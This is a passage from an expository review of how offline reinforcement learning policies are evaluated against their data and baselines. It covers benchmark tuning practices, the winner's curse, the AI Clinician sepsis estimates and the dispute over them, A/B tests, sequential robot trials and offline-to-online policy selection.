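*NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark with smaller datasets collected by more cautious policies, compared offline methods with a deterministic version of the behaviour policy. Of the methods it tested, only CQL did better than both this policy and one trained by behaviour cloning. That result is five years old and is weak evidence about current methods, but few later papers include such a demanding comparison.

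When the data come from a whole training run, improvement also depends on which behaviour policy is used as the baseline. The medium-replay average of 15.0 covers every policy the agent passed through, from random to half-trained. The clone beats this average with 25.0, but the training run ended with a policy at about the medium level, which is 44.3. Replacing that final policy with the clone would therefore lower the score.

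*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025) trains IQL on the complete log of an online agent's learning and compares the result with the agent's own policy after the same number of steps. A score of 100 equals the agent's score after a longer run. On a task where a simulated hand hammers a nail, IQL scored 180.3 and the agent 38.8, with standard errors of 38.8 and 19.6 over ten seeds. On a task where the hand turns a pen, the scores were 128.1 and 108.1. The procedure may spend some of its steps trying out policies in the simulator, so this isn't purely offline learning.

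Most papers make only the third comparison, between algorithms, and they call the rival algorithms "baselines". *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), for example, reports the best score on four of seven datasets and a total well above that of "the strongest baseline", TD3+BC. A clinic or a factory can't tell from these results whether the learned policy would beat the one it already uses.

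A table of benchmark scores comparing algorithms may mix results from different experiments. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) copies some competing algorithms' scores from an earlier paper because the original papers don't give detailed settings for the tasks involved. Omi and colleagues advise against copying scores unless the simulator version, scaling and test procedure are known to match.

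### The "probability of improvement"

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a measure that readers could easily take for the improvement rate. For algorithms X and Y and M tasks, it is

P(X > Y) = (1/M) × Σₘ P(Xₘ > Yₘ),

where Xₘ and Yₘ are the scores of one training run of each algorithm on task m. It estimates how likely X is to outperform Y on a task picked at random. To compute it for one task, one compares every run of X with every run of Y and takes the share of pairs that X wins.

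Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, each train on Hopper's expert data with five seeds. X scores 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98, and Y scores 70, 80, 91, 93 and 95. X scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairings of an X run with a Y run, so its probability of improvement over Y is 76%. But the data average 108.2, so none of the ten runs improves on the behaviour policy.

How ties are counted can also affect the result. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), a study of online learning on 61 Atari games, uses one version of the measure that counts a tie as a win and another that counts it as half a win. If every run of both algorithms had the same score, the first version would give 100% and the second 50%.

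Agarwal and colleagues note that the measure ignores the size of the gain, but it is useful for checking claims of progress. On Procgen, a set of 16 games for online learning, they found that several published improvements were only 50–70% likely, and that one algorithm had a 40–50% chance of beating the algorithm it was reported to improve on. Papers in the field commonly use three to ten runs per task, and in an offline benchmark those runs normally use the same dataset and differ only in the seed.

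### Tuning on the test

Deep offline methods have many settings, which researchers can tune with a simulator, as Laroche and colleagues did for RaMDP's penalty. They can train 30 policies with different settings, run them all, and report the best, which someone with only logged data can't do.

Fu and colleagues set aside some D4RL tasks for tuning and others for final evaluation, because tuning inside the simulator leads to "over optimistic performance expectations". Jackson and colleagues find that many papers nevertheless tune with live evaluation, often without reporting how much of it they used.

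Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured the effect by asking what a user could expect with a budget of B live policies. They rank the N trained policies from worst to best and suppose that the user draws B of them at random and keeps the best. The policy at rank i is the one kept with probability

(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B,

and the expected result is the average of the returns with these weights. With 30 policies, the best one has a weight of 3% when B = 1 and 24% when B = 8.

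On a Hopper task from *NeoRL*, CQL's expected return rose from 1,773 when one policy could be tested live to 2,832 when 30 could, with no change to the algorithm. Cloning had only three policies, and its expected return rose from 1,794 with one to 2,179 with all three. It led for budgets of up to four policies, and CQL led for larger budgets. A table with only the final numbers would compare the best of 30 settings with the best of three. Two other algorithms, CRR and BREMEN, also switched order at a budget of eight.

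### Paying for every episode

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count policies, and they assume that trying one out reveals its true return. In practice a single episode gives only a noisy result. Jackson and colleagues therefore count episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings, so that nobody can choose a different range for each dataset. Their procedure has five steps:

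1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random.
4. Let a *bandit*, an algorithm that divides trials among options, choose which of the eight to try next. Each trial draws one stored return. The bandit favours policies with a high average so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
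5. After each trial, take the policy that looks best and record its true average return.

They repeat the last three steps 500 times and plot the average result against the number of episodes used. The left end of the curve shows what a user gets with almost no live testing, and the right end approaches what papers usually report.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, was best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was best at one or more budgets on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment did worse than behaviour cloning at every budget on the tasks other than walking and running. In their original papers, these methods were tested only on simulated movement tasks like walking and running.

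The results sometimes got worse as the budget grew. Jackson and colleagues trace this to *distractor policies*, which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always earns 100, and three others each earn 110 half of the time and 60 otherwise, for an average of 85. After one episode, the user has tried one policy at random, and its expected return is 88.75. After one episode of each, the user picks the steady policy only if all three others earned 60, which has a probability of 1/8, so the expected return falls to 86.9. The user needs many more episodes to tell from the averages that the steady policy is better.

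The procedure also helped in developing TD3-AWR, a new algorithm that combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL. TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven.

The confidence intervals around these curves are too narrow for a general claim. All 500 repetitions reuse the same 20 policies, so the intervals don't account for how the curves would change with 20 newly trained ones. The procedure also compares algorithms only with each other, though the plot could include a line for the data's average return.

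### 162,864 policies

Omi and colleagues tuned far more heavily than earlier studies did. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half for continuous control, such as robots and mazes, and half for Atari games. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, and averaged each policy's score over 100 episodes.

In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% with outliers removed, the score varied more between settings than between seeds. Running five seeds of one configuration therefore usually measures the smaller source of variation. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources were about equal. On the continuous tasks, most of the gain from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize.

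The choice of datasets also affects who wins. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions, came first on the 57 continuous datasets together. Omi and colleagues then drew random subsets and checked how often another algorithm came first by both of their summary measures:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

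Many published comparisons are about as small as the first three rows. Omi and colleagues also searched 8,000 random subsets and found, for each of three algorithms, benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets that ranked it first. A researcher could therefore probably find a respectable-looking set of tasks that favors a chosen algorithm. Rankings also carried over poorly between datasets from people, from trained agents and from scripted controllers.

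Their two summary measures come from Agarwal and colleagues. The *interquartile mean* averages the middle half of the scores. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below 1, with any score above 1 counting as no shortfall. On the relative scale, the gap measures how much worse policies perform than their own data, and gains on one task can't offset losses on another.

On Atari, filtered cloning, which imitates only the episodes with the highest returns, was the best method by both measures, with an interquartile mean of 0.99 and a gap of 0.18. Ordinary cloning came second with 0.95 and 0.20, and CQL third with 0.91 and 0.23. Filtered cloning thus typically did about as well as its data, but it did much worse on some games.

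Without live tuning, the results are much worse. On 25 tasks that Omi and colleagues held out for this test, six algorithms had an interquartile mean of 0.47 with the default settings of a popular software library. Settings that had worked well on other tasks raised it to 0.70, and full tuning on each task raised it to 0.93. The 0.70 figure is the most relevant for a user who has only a log, and it is well below the data's average.

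### How often tuned policies beat their data

Because the scores are relative to the data, the per-dataset results also allow a simple count of scores above 1. For ACT, the overall winner on the continuous tasks, the count is 28 of 57:

| Group of datasets | ACT above the data's average |
| --- | --- |
| Standard robot tasks (MuJoCo) | 21 of 28 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 5 of 12 |
| Kitchen tasks | 2 of 3 |
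| Four-legged robot in a maze | 0 of 6 |
| Ball in a maze | 0 of 8 |

ACT equalled the average on two more of the standard robot tasks. A planner produced the maze data by steering through a list of waypoints and remembering which ones it had passed. The task is harder for a learned policy without that memory, which may explain the zero scores.

Omi and colleagues dropped five Atari games with almost no reward, leaving 52. Filtered cloning scored above the data's average on 28 of them, ordinary cloning on 25, CQL on 24, and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, on 12. BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data, scored above the average on only 3 of the games but on 21 of the 57 continuous datasets.

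Even with heavy tuning, the leading methods beat the average of their data on only about half of the datasets. This count is probably too favourable for someone who works purely offline, because each score is an average over the best quarter of settings, chosen by their live scores. Testing 200 settings for 100 episodes each took about 20,000 live episodes for every algorithm and dataset.

The winner's curse also raises these scores. Suppose every setting produced a policy exactly as good as the data, and the relative return of a single episode had a standard deviation of 0.3. A 100-episode average would then have a standard error of 0.03. The mean of the best quarter of such averages would be about 1.27 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would be 1.04 instead of 1. Twelve of ACT's 28 successes are by margins of less than 0.05. On Atari, the 95% interval is entirely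 above 1 for 22 of filtered cloning's 28 games, but these intervals don't correct for the selection or account for the error in the data's average.

That error can be large. Some of the robot-hand datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations. In Pong, a clone has a relative score of 1.87. Copying an agent is unlikely to nearly double its result, so the recorded average is probably too low, perhaps because some recordings end in the middle of a game.

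A score above 1 also doesn't mean that learning from rewards helped, because ordinary cloning and ACT can beat the data without using rewards. In a task where the policy must balance a pole on a cart, with data from a barely trained agent, cloning scored 1.59 and ACT 1.50. BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC, which do learn from rewards, all scored 11.13.

The count of 28 of 57 includes each dataset only once, so unlike an improvement rate from repeated simulations, it doesn't show how often ACT would succeed with another sample from the same source. The tasks also aren't a random sample from any population, since 28 of them belong to one family of simulated robots and many differ only in how long the recorded agent had trained. A binomial interval around 49% would therefore be misleading, and the figure can't be used to predict the chance of success on a new problem such as the clinic's.

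## Estimates from real logs and trials in running systems

Unlike a benchmark's users, a hospital has no simulator, so it can't check an estimate of a new treatment policy's value without treating patients.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known estimate of this kind is for the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours, the policy recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions, and estimated the transition probabilities from intensive-care records in Boston. They then computed the best policy for this model, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The return was +100 if the patient survived and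 −100 if not.

They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different random splits of 17,083 admissions and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound on its value, estimated on held-out patients. On 79,073 admissions from a second database, that policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

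The AI Clinician's developers concluded that its treatment choices were on average reliably better than the doctors'. The trade press article *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody could have observed this, because each patient got only one treatment.

Converting the values into death rates shows the size of the claimed effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 steps per patient, a survivor counts for about 88 points. The doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% in the records, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Even without discounting, the policy's mortality would be about 8%, about half the recorded rate. New sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade, so an error in the estimate is more likely than an improvement this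 large from changing the doses of two existing treatments.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, examined such estimates in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a similar policy and the same Boston database. Their policy always picks a single action, so a patient counts towards the estimate only if the doctors chose that action at every step. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always makes the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted.

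With 25 patients and a mortality of 21%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a policy that prevented a quarter of deaths would be hard to distinguish from one that prevented none.

The AI Clinician study avoided weights of exactly zero by evaluating a policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 1% is spread evenly over the remaining 24 actions, a single disagreement with the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The study's second database was also much larger. If the same share of its patients counted, the estimate would rest on about 500 patients, and its standard error would be much smaller. But a larger database doesn't correct for those patients being unusual.

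The choice of estimator mattered too. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but with a weighted estimate that didn't use a model, this advantage disappeared and never treating anyone appeared best. The estimate for that policy counts only patients who got neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues also grouped the patients into 100 states five times, from different random starting points. The policies from the other four groupings agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Two policies can differ and be equally good, but the dose recommended to a doctor would depend on the random starting point.

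The AI Clinician paper also offered as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so under all three policies the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were mostly the sickest.

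This confounding can also affect what an algorithm learns. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records got aggressive treatment and many died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis treatment policy from simulated records and estimated its performance with weighted importance sampling and with a learned model. When they ran the policy in the simulator, it did poorly, and both estimates proved too high.

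### The dispute over untreated patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same problem in the AI Clinician's own results. In most of the 500 repetitions, giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that patients who die despite good care lower the doctors' score but barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated them differently, because the estimate for that policy gives them almost no weight.

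They also built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients, using one-hour time steps. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for many hours, this version recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the second version was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing. This seems fair. On the first point, they answered that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, so they argue it can't benefit from the same bias.

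I find that answer only half convincing. It explains why the no-drug estimate is wrong, but the AI Clinician's estimate also depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatments it recommends, and those patients could be unusual in some other way.

They also reported that when their model simulated patients under the doctors' treatments, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the recorded data. Data on those treatments are plentiful, so the match is little evidence of what would happen under different treatments.

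Both sides agreed that the system needed prospective testing, and Komorowski and colleagues described it as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Several of them had just joined Gottesman in writing *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which advises readers to ask how many patients an estimate really uses and whether the algorithm had all the information the doctors had.

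Two follow-up studies of the AI Clinician are observational. They don't assign patients to its policy at random, so they can't show that it saves lives. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in four intensive care units to check that the software runs reliably in real time. The second study, listed in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, was planned for 64 participants. According to MedPath, clinicians in this study say whether a suggested dose seems appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still described most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

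### The best of 500 estimates

The winner's curse gets worse as the number of policies grows. Suppose 500 policies all have a true value of 50, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 80 on average, roughly 30 above the policy's true value.

| Number of equally good policies | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard errors |
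| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

For n policies, the average excess is at most σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard error. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use this bound in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. The bound grows slowly with n, rising by only about half a standard error from 100 policies to 500. Halving the standard error halves the bound, which is a much larger reduction than cutting the number of policies from 500 to 100.

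If the policies really differ, choosing the highest estimate is still sensible, but the estimate itself is too high. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and m the multiplier from the table. If the true values are also normally distributed, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of

m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With σ = τ = 10 and 500 policies, the winner has an average estimate of 93 and an average true value of 71.5. The clinic would gain a lot by choosing it over a typical policy, but only half as much as estimated.

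Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, as the AI Clinician paper did, doesn't solve the problem. If each of 500 lower bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, about 25 will be, and the highest is likely to be one of them. The paper reports that the best policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound once enough models had been built, but building more models raises the highest lower bound even if none of the new policies is better.

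They then evaluated the chosen policy on a second database that they had not used to choose it. This removes the selection effect from the 84.5 figure, but not the confounding or the dependence on unusual patients.

### When doctors see the advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis system on records and in a randomised experiment with doctors. The system estimates a patient's risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans and recommends the one with the lowest risk.

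Weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients held out from training estimated that the system's value was 2.97 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a measure that combines survival with changes in the severity of illness. The difference was −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems and −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) for those whose viable treatments varied most. Both of these subgroup intervals include zero, but in each subgroup the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did for other patients.

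Next, 228 critical care physicians received up to six difficult written cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated all the possible treatments beforehand. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without help. For the other cases, the physician saw one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random.

| Who decides | Share of optimal decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
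| The system's recommendation, always followed | 31.8% |
| Physicians who saw the recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians who saw two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians who saw options to avoid | 42.9% |

The overall estimate from the records favoured the system, but on these cases its recommendations were clearly worse than the physicians' decisions. The two results are compatible, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the estimates for complex patients had already suggested that the system did worse than physicians. A hospital that looked only at the overall estimate would have missed this weakness on difficult cases, where doctors most want help.

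Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring dose instead, which was frequently good. Always following the system is therefore a different policy from showing its advice to physicians. Decisions were optimal 31.8% of the time under the first policy and 56.3% under the second. The estimate from the records is for the first policy, but a hospital would probably adopt the second.

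The experiment doesn't establish that the advice helps. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and the outcome measured was the experts' opinion of a written case rather than patient survival.

### A coin toss for each new patient

In an *A/B test*, a company or clinic assigns each new person at random to the baseline or the new policy and compares the average outcomes. Random assignment rules out hidden confounding, and the comparison needs no importance weights because each group's outcomes come from the policy assigned to it.

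The clinic should randomise patients rather than individual texts. Its policy may base the second text on the response to the first, so each patient has to stay under the same policy until the appointment.

Suppose the clinic has trained 16 policies offline and picks the one with the highest estimated gain, which is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3. It assigns 2,000 patients to this policy and 2,000 to the baseline, with these results:

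| | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline estimate of the gain | 8 points |
| Attendance under the baseline | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| Attendance under the new policy | 1,270 of 2,000 (63.5%) |
| Gain in the live test | 3.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.5) |

The new policy is better, but the offline prediction lies outside the interval. Selection alone could explain the difference. If the 16 policies were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would be too high by an average of 1.77 × 3 = 5.3 points.

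A live test can thus support a claim of improvement without relying on the model that produced the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. The claim applies only to patients like those who took part, under the conditions at the time. The clinic would need almost 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of only 1 point with a one-sided 5% test.

### Stopping a robot trial early

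Robot experiments are usually much smaller, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Suppose a new policy picks up a cup in 14 of 20 trials and the old one in 10 of 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 50.

Adding trials until the difference becomes significant raises the error rate, just as repeating a safety test does. When two policies are equally good, checking a two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points gives about a 19% chance of finding a difference between them.

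A *sequential test* allows for this checking from the start. One simple version works as follows:

1. Run both policies once under the same conditions, in random order.
2. Start with a score of 1. If only the new policy succeeds, multiply the score by 1.6. If only the old policy succeeds, multiply it by 0.4. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Declare the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20. If it hasn't, run another pair or give up.

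If the new policy is no better, a pair with only one success is at least as likely to favour the old policy as the new one. The average multiplier for such a pair is then at most (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The experimenter can therefore check the score after every pair and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an improvement.

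| Pairs in which only the old policy succeeded | Pairs needed in which only the new policy succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

If the true success rates are 80% and 50%, the sequential test takes about 35 pairs on average. A conventional test with 95% power would need about 49, and because that number is set in advance, it can't stop early. The sequential test might stop after ten pairs in an easy comparison.

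Smaller differences take much longer to detect. With success rates of 60% and 50%, the multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 are too far from 1, so the score usually shrinks. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would work, but the test would take about 300 pairs on average. The experimenter must choose the multipliers in advance, or base each choice only on earlier pairs. Trying several sets on the finished data and reporting the best one would bring back the selection problem.

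The 5% limit also holds only if the conditions don't change in a way that favours one policy. If an engineer adjusts the camera for the new policy halfway through, the score no longer compares the same two policies. A success with one cup on one table also doesn't show that the new policy is better at picking up other objects.

### Spending live trials on choosing a policy

Some recent methods use a limited number of live trials to choose among policies trained offline, and to train them further. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, published such a method in May. For each of 16 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, they trained 16 policies with four algorithms and different settings. The live stage then repeats these steps:

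1. Pick the policy with the most promising forecast, using offline estimates to break ties at the start.
2. Train it for 10,000 steps in the environment and measure its return over another 10,000.
3. Update the forecast of how good it could become with the remaining budget, using the upper end of the plausible range.

When the budget runs out, the method selects the policy with the highest measured return. A budget of 160,000 steps allows only eight rounds, so at least half of the 16 policies are never tried. In the table, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the best result possible with that budget if the future were known in advance.

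| How the policy is chosen | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Highest offline estimate | 31.0 |
| Highest offline estimate, then live training | 36.7 |
| Live evaluation of all 16, no further training | 78.5 |
| The adaptive method | 85.0 |

The best of the 16 offline policies scored 79.0 on average, so good policies were usually available, but selecting by offline estimate failed to identify them. On one dataset, the policy with the highest estimate scored 22.7, while another in the same set scored 100.

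The adaptive method's average lead of 6.5 points over plain live evaluation comes mostly from one dataset. On random data from the hopping robot, all the offline policies performed poorly, and further training raised the score from 3.8 to 62.1. Without that dataset, the average lead is about 3 points. Plain live evaluation did better on 6 of the 16 datasets.

The July version, by Bozkurt and colleagues, drops the offline estimates because they can be very inaccurate. It forecasts each policy's progress by fitting a straight line to its recent results. With a million live steps, it averaged 82.3 over nine environments. Using all the steps to train one randomly chosen policy averaged 64.3, and dividing them equally among all 16 policies averaged 63.1.

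A million steps is a large budget, as big as most of the offline datasets in that study and ten times the size of the smallest. With 750,000 steps the average fell to 76.6, and on some tasks the method did worse than training a single policy. On medium data for the hopping robot, it scored 45.7, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, while the single policy scored 55.4.

These averages don't guarantee a good result in any single deployment. Each comes from only four seeds per dataset, and even four successes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate of about 53%. All the "live" steps took place in simulators, where a fall does no damage. The tables omit the behaviour policy, so they don't show how often the chosen policy would improve on the one that produced the data.

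Both methods output the policy with the highest measured return, so that measurement is likely to be too high. In the July version, it is the highest of about 200 measurements. A user who wants evidence about the chosen policy would need to hold back part of the budget, stop training, and compare that policy with the baseline on fresh episodes.
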